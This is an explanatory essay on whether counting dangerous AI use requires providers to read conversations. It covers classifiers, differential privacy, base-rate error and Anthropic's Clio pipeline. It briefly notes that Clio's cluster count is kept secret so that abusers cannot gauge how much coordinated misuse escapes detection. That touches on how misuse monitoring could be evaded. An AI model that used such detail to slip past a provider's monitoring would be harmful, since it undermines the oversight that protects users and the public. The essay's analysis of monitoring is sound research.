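# Provider Content Inspection Behind Aggregate Counts of Dangerous AI Use

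## What aggregate risk telemetry is and why it begins with reading

Aggregate risk telemetry is the regular reporting of counts or rates of dangerous AI use, without names or the text of anyone's conversations. For example, a company might report how many requests for help with malware its models received in March, and how many for help with growing a pathogen. The figures could go to a government, the public, or both. Officials would learn whether a danger is growing, but they would not receive a list of users.

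Providers would do the reporting. A provider is a company that runs an AI model for other people and receives their requests, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. An interaction is one request together with the model's response. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out a task over dozens of steps with tools such as a web browser, and the whole session can then count as one interaction.

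The rival proposal, per-agent identity, would give each AI agent a persistent identifier that lets others trace its actions to a responsible person or company. A bank that noticed an agent moving money strangely could find out whose agent it was. But people will use agents for their shopping, letters and research, so the same identifier could expose much of their ordinary lives. Aggregate counts seem less intrusive, but people disagree about whether they protect privacy, because something has to decide which interactions to count. Some think privacy is safe as long as only totals leave the company. Others think privacy is already lost when the company reads the interactions, whatever happens to the totals. Some engineers hope to do the reading inside machines that nobody can look into.

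### Who has asked for counts

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments know too little about what happens to AI systems after release, and list data that governments should request from companies. Most of it is ordinary economic information, such as the number of users and how heavily each industry or region uses the models. One entry is misuse statistics, such as declined requests and account closures. As a precedent for regular data sharing, they cite Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated figures from payment companies. They propose both voluntary requests and legislation, and warn that the companies that volunteer may be unrepresentative.

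The entry for misuse lists two drawbacks. Published figures could teach attackers something, and a duty to report misuse gives a company a reason to detect less of it. The second drawback matters for everything below, because a count of misuse always depends partly on how hard someone looked for it.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compared agent identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. By their definition, an identifier may show only that some AI agent took part in an exchange, or it may single out one agent and so connect an action to its user, its developer and the company serving it. They acknowledge that if agents stand in for people across many activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the people. They present aggregates as a way to limit access, with an outside party receiving summary statistics instead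 of individual records. They also suggest compiling statistics from the identifiers, and Stein and colleagues want governments to support identifiers too. Neither paper goes as far as proposing telemetry *instead of* identity.

No law yet requires a provider to report how many dangerous interactions it handled. The closest is California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* bars identifiers and personal information from the report. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have counted the interactions in which operators detected suicidal ideation. The enacted version counts referrals instead, but a referral still goes out only after software has noticed something in the conversation.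 The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims tells operators that they will need logs good enough to tally the referrals. Oregon has a similar duty, according to *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, from the crisis-support organisation Lines for Life. Both laws cover self-harm but not malware or weapons.

By contrast, laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Each report describes one event, so even a hundred of them would not show how often people attempt dangerous uses. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, but this information will cover incidents, and the state rather than developers will aggregate it. The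 U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June 2026, would give developers seven days to describe a reportable event or capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three larger federal bills on December 4. Those bills centre on testing models and blocking dangerous ones, and all three remain proposals.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, may unintentionally bring Europe closer to having statistics on AI misuse. Stein and colleagues treat the moderation statistics under that law as a precedent for misuse statistics. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier, with compliance due by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It is unclear how much ChatGPT's moderation figures will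 reveal about dangerous use. Anthropic already voluntarily publishes the number of accounts it has banned, appeals it has processed, reports of child-abuse material it has made and requests it has received from police, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These counts measure enforcement, and a banned account may have made one request or ten thousand.

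### One request, from keyboard to total

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for code that scans a network for open ports. The browser encrypts the request, so an eavesdropper sees only scrambled bytes. The provider's server then decrypts it into plaintext, or readable text, because in an ordinary deployment the model computes on the words themselves. A classifier, which is a model that assigns interactions to categories such as help with malware, runs alongside the chatbot's model and scores the request, the answer, or both. If the score passes a threshold, the software flags the interaction as possibly belonging to a dangerous category. At the end of the month, a script adds up the flags and the provider reports the total.

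The total contains no words or names, but a classifier had to read users' words to produce it. Chan and colleagues base their whole scheme on the fact that whoever runs an agent can by default see its inputs and outputs. Stein and colleagues add that providers already analyse usage to catch misuse, mostly automatically. So if a provider already runs a malware classifier, reporting the total need not add any reading. It does add reading if the provider runs no such classifier, or if a government asks for a category that nobody was looking for.

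The argument is short enough to write down. Let $X$ be all the interactions in a month, and let $f(x)$ equal 1 if interaction $x$ is dangerous and 0 if it is not. The count is

$$C = \sum_{x \in X} f(x).$$

What $f$ returns depends on what $x$ says. Now let $g$ be any privacy step that the provider applies to the total, such as rounding it, withholding it when it is small, or adding random noise. The public sees

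$$g\Big(\sum_{x \in X} f(x)\Big).$$

Software must compute $f$ on the interactions to get the sum, and it needs the sum to compute $g$. However strong $g$ is, it cannot change what $f$ has already processed. The same order holds for outputs more elaborate than a single number. Clio, the Anthropic system described in Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), reports broad patterns of use, and it starts by having models summarise raw conversations.

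In this argument, "reading" means only that a machine takes in content and produces a label that depends on it. No person has to look at the content, and the algebra doesn't specify whose machine it is. The provider could also strip names from the text before classifying it, which would provide some worthwhile privacy, but $f$ would still have to take in the request.

The best-known choice of $g$ is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ neighbours if they are identical except for one person's data. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

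$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

In plain words, any figure that comes out would have been almost as likely if any one person had never used the service. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the probabilities with and without that person can differ. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ they can differ by a factor of about 1.1, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ by about 2.7.

The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero) of scale $k/\varepsilon$, where $k$ is the most that one person can add to the count. If each person can add at most one flag and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a true total of 95 might come out as 94 or 97, which is a small loss of accuracy. This method suits numbers far better than prose, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's rich textual descriptions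 make such formal guarantees hard to apply. The guarantee also covers only what people can learn from the output of $M$. Because $M$ takes the dataset $D$ as its input, the guarantee doesn't limit what the party running $M$ has already seen.

### Inspection, access and retention

The complaint that "the company reads your chats" can mean several things, and much of the argument about telemetry comes from confusing them. Content inspection means that software or people examine the content of an interaction to label it. Provider access means that the provider's staff or ordinary systems can see the content. Retention means that somebody keeps the text afterwards.

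A provider can inspect content while retaining little or none of it. Chan and colleagues compare a messaging app whose filter deletes a harmful message immediately with one that logs every chat. They also found cloud companies that offered some customers language models with no logging but checked for abuse in real time. Google's "no logging" option at the time still kept logs for 72 hours.

A provider can also have access to text without inspecting it. The same paper mentions business arrangements under which customers could switch off safety filters and moderation classifiers. Those customers' text still passes through the provider's machines in readable form, but no $f$ runs on it, so their interactions are missing from any total. Sealed processing, which runs computation in isolated hardware designed to keep its operator from looking inside, could allow inspection without provider access.

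A provider can inspect content without a human reading it. Stein and colleagues write that misuse monitoring is usually so automated that few employees need to see chat logs. However, the technology site BGR reported in October 2025, in *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, that OpenAI combines automated tools with human review. The formal argument above concerns only inspection, and a telemetry law could in principle require inspection while forbidding retention and restricting access.

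### Counting without reading

Providers can count requests by metadata, such as their time, length, account and computing use, without reading them, but metadata is a poor guide to whether the use is dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying the hardware might spot very large deployments of agents by how much computing they use. This could show that somebody is running fifty thousand agents, but not whether the agents are answering customers or defrauding them. Metadata is even less useful for single requests, since a wedding toast and a phishing email can have the same length, arrive at the same hour and use the same amount of computing.

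Sometimes even the text of a request doesn't show whether it is abusive. BGR quotes OpenAI's admission that requests to translate something, modify code or build a website may be innocent or abusive depending on context, and says the company looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Some of those patterns probably appear in metadata, for instance when forty accounts open on the same afternoon and behave identically, so metadata can help decide where to look. But $f$ may also need several interactions at once, and a record of which account they came from. The sum over separate interactions therefore understates how much information a realistic count needs.

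Surveys require no access to the provider's systems. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and Stein and colleagues concede that a survey may be enough to measure the size of the user base. But surveys won't work for dangerous use, because few people will tell an interviewer that they asked for help with a nerve agent. If the behaviour is rare, a survey of ordinary size will also miss the people who do it. Chat logs that users donate contain more detail, but Stein and colleagues note that people behave differently when they know they are sharing. Researchers also still have to read the donated logs.

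A provider can classify only what the model wrote, not what the user wrote. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors of this kind built at Microsoft. They score each response for eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, including claiming to be conscious, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, and promising to agree with the user no matter what. The scores can then be used for longer-term monitoring. One stated reason for the design is to limit the handling of sensitive user text, which it does.

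The method still exposes content, though, because a response usually reveals the question. Anyone who reads three paragraphs about managing a particular illness, or about the grounds for contesting a will, knows roughly what the user asked. The method also fits Microsoft's subject better than it fits dangerous use. Claiming to have feelings is the chatbot's own behavior, but whether a port scanner is for defending a network or attacking one depends on the user, and any evidence of that purpose will often be in the request.

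Context caused problems even in the favourable case. A large language model acting as judge flagged 26.7% of responses in excerpts from Replika, a companion app, as claiming to have a physical body. Akpinar and colleagues traced much of this to role-play, where the chatbot narrates its gestures between asterisks. They leave open whether the judge was identifying real claims or mistaking fiction for them.

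The last candidate is to classify the model's internal activations instead of the text. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model produces as it processes a request, and they represent what it has processed so far. A probe is a small classifier that works on those numbers. Akpinar and colleagues cite recent safety systems that use probes as a low-compute first screen, but object that such methods are hard to apply across models because they need access to a model's internals. The privacy gain is small. The model computes its activations from the plaintext, so if $h(x)$ stands for the activations and $p$ for the probe, then $f(x) = p(h(x))$ is still a function of what $x$ says. Not having a separate system handle the sentences may help somewhat, but the sensitive output is the label "this person asked about pathogens", and a probe yields the same label as any other classifier.

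### A hundred dangerous requests in a hundred million

One reading per interaction isn't enough, and an example with invented figures shows why. A provider handles 100 million interactions in a month, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would make it a very good classifier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
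| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary | about 100,000 | about 99,899,900 | 99,999,900 |
| All | about 100,095 | about 99,899,905 | 100,000,000 |

If the provider reports the number of flags, it reports 100,095 dangerous interactions when there were 100. False flags outnumber true ones by more than a thousand to one because there are so many ordinary interactions that can be wrongly flagged.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which epidemiologists use when a medical test has known error rates. Write $n$ for the number of interactions, $C$ for the true number of dangerous ones, $s$ for the share of dangerous ones that the classifier catches, $\alpha$ for the false-flag rate and $F$ for the number of flags. Then on average

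$$F = sC + \alpha(n - C), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{C} = \frac{F - \alpha n}{s - \alpha}.$$

With the invented figures, $\hat{C} = (100{,}095 - 100{,}000)/(0.95 - 0.001)$, or about 100. The correction works perfectly only if the provider knows $\alpha$ exactly.

Suppose the provider believes the false-flag rate is 0.1%, but the real rate is 0.1001%, a difference of one in a million. The classifier now produces about 100 extra false flags, and the estimated number of dangerous interactions rises by about 105, from 100 to 205. If the real rate is 0.0999%, the estimate falls by the same amount, to about minus 5. To measure the rate with a standard error of one in a million, the provider would need to run the classifier on roughly a billion interactions that it already knew to be ordinary, which is ten times its monthly traffic.

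Even if the provider knew the false-flag rate exactly, chance alone would make the figure unreliable. If false flags are independent, their number will vary from month to month with a standard deviation of about 316, which becomes about 333 in the corrected estimate. The noise that differential privacy would add is negligible by comparison.

Even if officials could accept a wrong level, the number of flags would not reliably show them the trend. If dangerous use doubled from 100 to 200, the flags would rise from about 100,095 to about 100,190, and nobody could distinguish that increase from ordinary monthly variation.

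Real detectors' results differ by far more than one in a million. Akpinar and colleagues ran four detectors on the same 10,066 responses from WildChat, a public archive of chatbot conversations. The language-model judge flagged 0.4% of responses and one of the trained classifiers flagged 3.8%, nearly ten times as many, though both covered the same eight behaviours. A two-stage detector flagged 1.5%, which is odd because it should flag only responses that the judge also flags, so it is safer to rely on the spread than on any single figure. Claims of consciousness are a vaguer target than nerve agents, so these rates do not carry over to dangerous use, but the dependence on the choice of detector very likely does.

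The provider needs a second, closer reading to make the count usable. A stronger model or a person, slower but more careful than the first screen, reviews the 100,095 flagged interactions, a thousandth of the provider's traffic, and throws out the false flags. Microsoft's two-stage detector works this way, with a lightweight classifier screening everything and a language-model judge reviewing only the candidates. On WildChat this cut the judge's workload by 97.1%. On test data with human labels, precision (the share of flags that are right) was 0.86, against 0.76 for the lightweight classifier alone. The second reader also has to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming one in a thousand of the 100,000 false flags would add 100 to the count and roughly double it.

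Reading only flagged interactions also leaves out whatever the classifier missed. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that because they checked only flagged responses in their tests, they could not estimate how many cases the detectors had missed or how common the behaviours were. To learn that, somebody has to look at interactions that raised no flag. In the example, only 5 of the almost 100 million unflagged interactions are dangerous. A random sample of a million would contain none of them about 95% of the time, and finding none would show only that the classifier had probably missed fewer than 300. A sensible provider would sample most heavily among interactions that fell just short of the threshold, and would also test its classifier on dangerous requests written for the purpose.

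Akpinar and colleagues recommend using synthetic and outside data for such tests, to spare users from routine human review. They also caution that a detector's calibration depends on the data, and that nobody should assume it carries over unchanged to live traffic. That caution is hard to dismiss when an error of one in a million doubles the estimate. A usable count of rare dangerous use therefore also needs a closer second look at real conversations, both the flagged ones and a sample of the unflagged ones. Almost everyone whose conversation gets that second look will have done nothing dangerous. In the example, finding 95 dangerous interactions means examining about 100,000 ordinary ones among the flags alone.

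## The view that privacy is protected if only counts leave the provider

Defenders of aggregate telemetry can accept that a usable count requires a closer look at many harmless conversations and still deny that the people who wrote them lose any privacy. On their view, people lose privacy when somebody learns something about them, and nobody does if software examines a conversation only to decide whether to add one to a total. The government receives a number, and the provider gets nothing it didn't already have. Defenders are assuring users that what they have entrusted to the provider will go no further, not that they are protected from the provider itself.

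This defence holds only if software also does the second, closer review of the flagged interactions, because a human reviewer would learn something from them under any account of privacy.

### The provider already has the text

Because the provider has to decrypt a question to answer it, the classifier works on text that the provider already holds. In the notation of information theory,

$$H(f(X) \mid X) = 0,$$

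where $X$ is the text, $f(X)$ is the label, and $H$ measures how much uncertainty about the label remains for someone who has the text. None remains, because anyone with the text and the classifier could work the label out. In principle, then, classification gives the provider no new information.

Labels let a provider with 100 million conversations find out in seconds which customers asked about pathogens, which it wouldn't know if the conversations were unsorted. Tamkin and colleagues give the volume of messages as one reason for building Clio, since no human team could meaningfully analyse millions a day. Defenders can reply that a count doesn't need lasting labels. Once the second look is over, software can raise the total from 94 to 95 and discard the label, leaving the provider no better able to find the person. That reply is fair if the provider does discard the labels, but a provider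 that also wants to ban abusive accounts has a reason to keep them.

Providers such as Anthropic also run misuse classifiers for their own purposes, so a reporting duty would add little inspection for most conversations. But Anthropic leaves certain trusted organisations out of Clio, even for safety investigations, because they have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing them. A national count that included these business customers could well require analysis that nobody does today.

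### Whether software can invade privacy

In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), the American judge Richard Posner defended the National Security Agency's electronic surveillance of Americans outside the framework of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. He wrote that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". There was too much data for people to read, so computers first searched it for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. He argued that this search did not invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it kept most of the data from ever reaching an intelligence officer.

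Posner's argument about sentience is probably the weaker of his two. The other, that machine screening replaces human reading, holds whether or not computers are sentient. In the earlier example, 99.9% of interactions go no further than the first classifier. If the alternative were human moderators, almost everyone would be better off with the software.

The privacy blog TeachPrivacy objected that on Posner's reasoning the government could collect everything about everybody, as long as computers did it. The objection is weaker against telemetry than against Posner's argument, because users already send their conversations to the provider to get answers, so counting requires no extra collection. The computers Posner described also picked out messages for officers to read, which counting software need not do.

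In the law-review essay *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner later distinguished a pure interest in concealment from the fear that someone will use the information. His example is a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country saw secretly taken nude photographs of her before they were destroyed. She suffers no practical harm, but her distress is real. If the stranger blackmails her, she has a different and stronger grievance. Software that only counts does not harm the first interest, because no stranger looks, but software can harm the second without any human involvement, for instance by suspending an account because of a flag. The fact that no person read the information is therefore a much better defence of counting than of automated enforcement.

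Prosecutors defended machine searches long before language models existed. According to The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, federal prosecutors obtained an order in 1995 to inspect all e-mail on Harvard's internal network for traffic that met specific criteria, after hackers had routed attacks through the network. The US attorney denied that the search violated users' privacy. Chopra (2014), in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, reports that a friend compared such programs to police dogs, because people find a dog's sniff less injurious than a search by a person. The US Supreme Court held in 1983 that a trained dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, partly because it reveals only whether the luggage contains illegal drugs. Chopra himself wants the law to treat smart programs as legal agents of whoever deploys them.

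The comparison to a sniffer dog fits well for a malware classifier that returns only yes or no. It fits less well for a model that writes a sentence about what each user wanted, which is more like an officer opening the suitcase and listing its contents in general terms.

Spam filtering is the most familiar precedent. E-mail companies scan messages for spam and malware, and most customers would complain if they stopped. Few people feel that spam filtering exposes their secrets. But a spam filter mainly benefits the person whose inbox it scans, whereas a count of dangerous requests benefits everyone else. The difference is smaller for malware filtering, because blocking an infected attachment also protects the people to whom the virus would have spread.

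### Privacy as actual access

Philosophers have a more general version of this argument. Some hold that people lose privacy when they lose control over information about themselves (the control account). Others hold that people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses the information (the access account). Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with a story about a diary.

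He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and coming back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. The stranger explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and never opened it. He had lost control of the diary, but he thinks he lost no privacy, because nobody read it. He argues that, likewise, a government that collects people's messages without accessing them has not violated their privacy. A defender of telemetry can say the same of a provider whose staff never open the conversations.

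Macnish does not think this makes collection harmless. In another version of the story, the stranger hasn't read the diary but pretends she has and demands £100,000. The owner's privacy is intact, but he is worse off than if she had read it out of curiosity and kept quiet. Whoever takes control of the information may gain by using it in a way that harms someone else, and people who know this may start to censor themselves. Macnish concludes that the harm can exceed that of an actual privacy violation. His account therefore supports defenders on what counts as a violation of privacy, but it doesn't show that provider inspection is acceptable.

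He also leaves open whether access by software counts, which is the question that matters most for telemetry. He assumes throughout that a human accesses the data, and says in his conclusion that he has not explored automated analysis. If automated access counts, he writes, then even on his own account there has been "a gross violation of privacy" covering all the data that the systems searched. Taken alone, the 2018 article supports the telemetry defence only if software doesn't count as a reader.

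One way to settle this is to say that only a reader that understands what it reads can diminish privacy. *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (Elliott and Soifer, 2022) gives an important role to beings capable of semantic understanding, and cites later work by Macnish among its sources for that idea. On such an account, a keyword search can't diminish anyone's privacy by itself. But Posner was writing about software that looked for phone numbers, whereas a current language model can summarise a marital argument and suggest who was being unreasonable. Whether that amounts to understanding is disputed, so defenders would be unwise to rest their whole case on the claim that it doesn't.

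Elliott and Soifer's account also offers defenders a safer argument. They trace the interest in privacy to people's concern about how others see them. People choose what to reveal to whom, watch the reactions, and learn about themselves from the results. Someone who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing rash might mind if a colleague found out, but is unlikely to care how a malware classifier scored the question. On this argument, inspection matters only if the information reaches someone whose opinion or power affects the user. The classifier's owner may have such power, so the defence depends on what the software passes on.

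### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Clio is the best-documented attempt to pass on only general patterns. Its published design dates from December 2024. To see how it works, suppose Maria, who lives in Leeds, asks Claude to improve a letter to her landlord, Mr Hobbs, about mould in her bedroom.

The first step is facet extraction. A facet is a question to be answered about every conversation in Clio's sample, such as what the user's overall request was. A small Claude model reads Maria's conversation and answers in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. It might write that the user asked for help with a complaint to a landlord about damp. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

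Next, a separate model converts that summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters. It tries to make

$$\sum_i \lVert e_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, $c(i)$ is the cluster that contains it, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average embedding in that cluster. In plain words, each summary joins the group whose average it most resembles, so Maria's lands among other letters to landlords. Anthropic keeps $k$ secret, because the number could help abusers work out how much coordinated activity they could get away with before it formed a cluster of its own.

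Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It checks the number of accounts because one person could produce enough conversations to fill a cluster. For each remaining cluster, a larger Claude model reads a random sample of 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, again under instructions to omit private information.

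The last safeguard is an automated privacy audit. A Claude model scores each cluster's title and description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (contains no identifying details). A score of 3, for text that might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, is acceptable. Clio removes the clusters that fail and arranges the rest into broader categories. An analyst would see something like "Write complaint letters to landlords" and a number. The first step should already have removed Maria, Leeds and Mr Hobbs, and the later steps are there in case it didn't.

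### What the tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on one million Claude.ai conversations from a week in October 2024 to find the most common uses, and on nearly 2.3 million to compare languages. They estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, it would cost about $49,000 to run Clio on the 100 million interactions in the earlier example, so cost is not a major obstacle to using it at that scale.

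To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio sorted 94% of them into the correct one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84% across 18 categories. They attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and part to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the test data and the sorting. Human reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

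An automated auditor scored a sample of real conversations for privacy at three stages. (The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its list of runs gives 25,000.) About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the first summary, this fell to about 1.5%. Nearly all the final cluster summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

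This is good evidence that names rarely survive the process by accident, but weaker evidence about harder cases. The auditor was a prompted Claude model, though it was right 98% of the time on 1,237 test examples, about half of them with fictional private details inserted. Tamkin and colleagues concede that several safeguards could fail together. The sample also consisted of ordinary conversations, so it provides little evidence about deliberate attacks on the summaries. The audit also counts information as private only if it identifies someone, however sensitive it is. The auditor's instructions include an example that gives a 5 to a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, because nothing in the description shows who the user is. That scoring makes sense if aggregation is meant to hide people from outsiders, but it wouldn't reassure someone who objects to any software handling that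 conversation.

A bigger difficulty for telemetry is that Clio finds common behaviour, whereas the most frightening uses are rare. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse. If three people in a month ask for help growing a pathogen, Clio's minimum cluster size will probably remove the result that officials wanted. Clio shows that a provider can publish broad patterns without exposing individual users, but counting rare dangers requires a targeted classifier and its own rule for small numbers.

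### What Anthropic has changed since 2024

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In a document on the renamed version, Anthropic describes much the same sequence of facets, clusters and minimum sizes. It also explains that the system tallies answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions without clustering them. This makes the tool more like telemetry, because one of those questions could be "Does this conversation ask for help with malware?"

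Outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR have now used it as well, each analysing roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The researchers received categories and counts but no prompts or responses, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, and Anthropic's staff checked every cluster name and description by hand before releasing them. Outsiders chose the questions and only totals left the company, which is close to what the defenders of telemetry have in mind.

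Some of the early restrictions have loosened. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for geographical analysis among its protections against misuse, and they published nothing about business customers. By January 2026 Anthropic (2026) was publishing breakdowns by country and region in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, along with findings about business and developer traffic. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the index to the company's "privacy-preserving data analysis system", without calling it Clio. A table of countries is unlikely to expose anybody, and economists have good uses for it, but within about a year the company was publishing the kind of breakdown it had ruled out as a precaution.

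### The version that leads back to accounts

Anthropic also uses a version of Clio to enforce its rules, and the results of that version can be traced to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues state this, and Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* repeated it in 2025.

| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster sizes | Yes | No |
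| Automated privacy audit | Yes | No |
| Results lead back to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who may see the results | Analysts, and the public when Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorised staff |

In one case, the safety version found a large cluster of requests, from many different accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues explain that staff can also use a worrying cluster title, such as one about misleading campaign fundraising e-mails, to pick out accounts for further review. A few designated employees may then read the flagged conversations themselves. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically punish anyone based on a cluster alone.

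None of this was secret, and catching a spam network is reasonable. But the case illustrates the main objection to the counts-only view, which is that a pipeline that produces anonymous totals can produce names after a change of settings.

The research version can't avoid this by never handling identities, because it has to check how many separate accounts each cluster contains. Let $a(x)$ be the account behind conversation $x$ and $c(x)$ its cluster. The number of accounts in cluster $j$ is

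$$n_j = \big|\{\,a(x) : c(x) = j\,\}\big|.$$

The expression inside the vertical bars is a list of accounts, and the bars give the list's length. The safety version lets authorised staff see the list. A simple telemetry count also has a list of accounts behind it if it limits each person to one flag, as the differential privacy calculation in the earlier example assumed. Software can't enforce that limit without knowing which flags belong to the same person.

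Defenders answer that rules can limit who sees the data and what they do with it. Access controls restrict the list to a few employees. Logs record who looked at it, so that an auditor can catch abuse afterwards. Purpose limits forbid using data for anything other than the reason it was gathered. Even Posner, who wanted the government to have far more data, said that it should use the data only to protect national security. Anthropic says that it has strict access controls, collects as little data as Clio needs and limits how long it keeps that data. Most people still use banks and hospitals, which rely on similar rules.

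These rules reduce the risk, but they depend on the company they are meant to restrain, which can always grant more access. An outsider reading a published total can't tell whether anyone also looked at the list. Macnish's point about control fits this case better than his point about access, because a user whose conversation no one has opened may have lost no privacy but is still exposed to the provider's later decisions.

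The defenders' better reply is that users are exposed because the provider holds readable conversations and knows whose they are, not because it counts them. The provider could search those conversations for names even if it had never reported a total, and abolishing telemetry would not remove that ability. The reply fails where the duty to report makes a provider label conversations it would otherwise have left alone, most likely those of customers with zero-retention agreements. A government that wanted a complete count would have a reason to end their exemption, especially if dangerous users started moving to those accounts.

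## The view that the provider's reading is itself the privacy loss

Customers with zero-retention agreements have negotiated some protection from their provider, but almost everyone else has no such contract. On a strict civil-liberties view, people without one lose privacy as soon as the provider examines what they wrote, even if it never publishes an aggregate count.

In December 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, compared chat logs to a handwritten diary. It gave examples of questions people might ask only a chatbot, such as how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. EFF says people expect these exchanges to be private, and it wants laws to minimise the personal data that companies collect, use, retain and disclose. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) backs a bill that would limit harmful uses of chat logs and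 stop companies from giving police access without a warrant.

These groups worry mainly about the police, though. In its December post, EFF urges companies to fight bulk demands for user data but says little about the companies' own scanning for abuse. EPIC's bill would even require monthly assessments of chatbots for emotional dependence and compulsive use, which would be hard to do well without examining some conversations. In a February 2026 Politico article about violent chatbot users, Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) called the problem "not an easy task" for any provider. The claim that the provider's reading is itself the privacy loss therefore goes further than these groups' statements. Several arguments support it, but some are much stronger against police referrals than against an aggregate count alone.

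### Bans and reports after a wrong flag

A classifier can harm someone even if no person reads the text. If it mistakes a novelist's question for a bomb-maker's and the account is closed, the novelist loses months of saved work.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag conversations and accounts, and trained staff then assess them in context. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI says human review matters because automated systems may miss "intent or nuance". But in *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI says only that staff "may" review flagged content, so software alone may decide some cases.

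Outsiders can't easily tell how often such systems are wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from a reported 1.45 million in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The share of bans that were mistaken is likely somewhere between those figures, because people who know they broke the rules probably appeal less often and some innocent people never appeal. The bans also cover breaches of Anthropic's terms and its rules on supported regions, and the published figures don't show how many began with a classifier reading a conversation.

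Wrongly reporting a user can do more damage than wrongly banning one. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the same period to the American clearing house for child-abuse material. Most came from matching files against known images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that assesses uncatalogued images. Anthropic gives no error rate for the classifier. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 that Google had flagged photographs a father took of his toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

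Evidence about chatbots is less clear. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) reproduces a notice from June 5 in which OpenAI admitted to incorrectly suspending some accounts. Later that month a user complained in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, about losing an account that OpenAI had approved for cybersecurity work. OpenAI restored the account and apologised, but it did not explain the error in the thread, and some users suspected a billing fault. These cases are therefore weak evidence about classifiers.

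They are somewhat better evidence about appeals. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained that no human had looked at an appeal against a ban. OpenAI's support staff replied that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually, but that they could not reopen a final decision.

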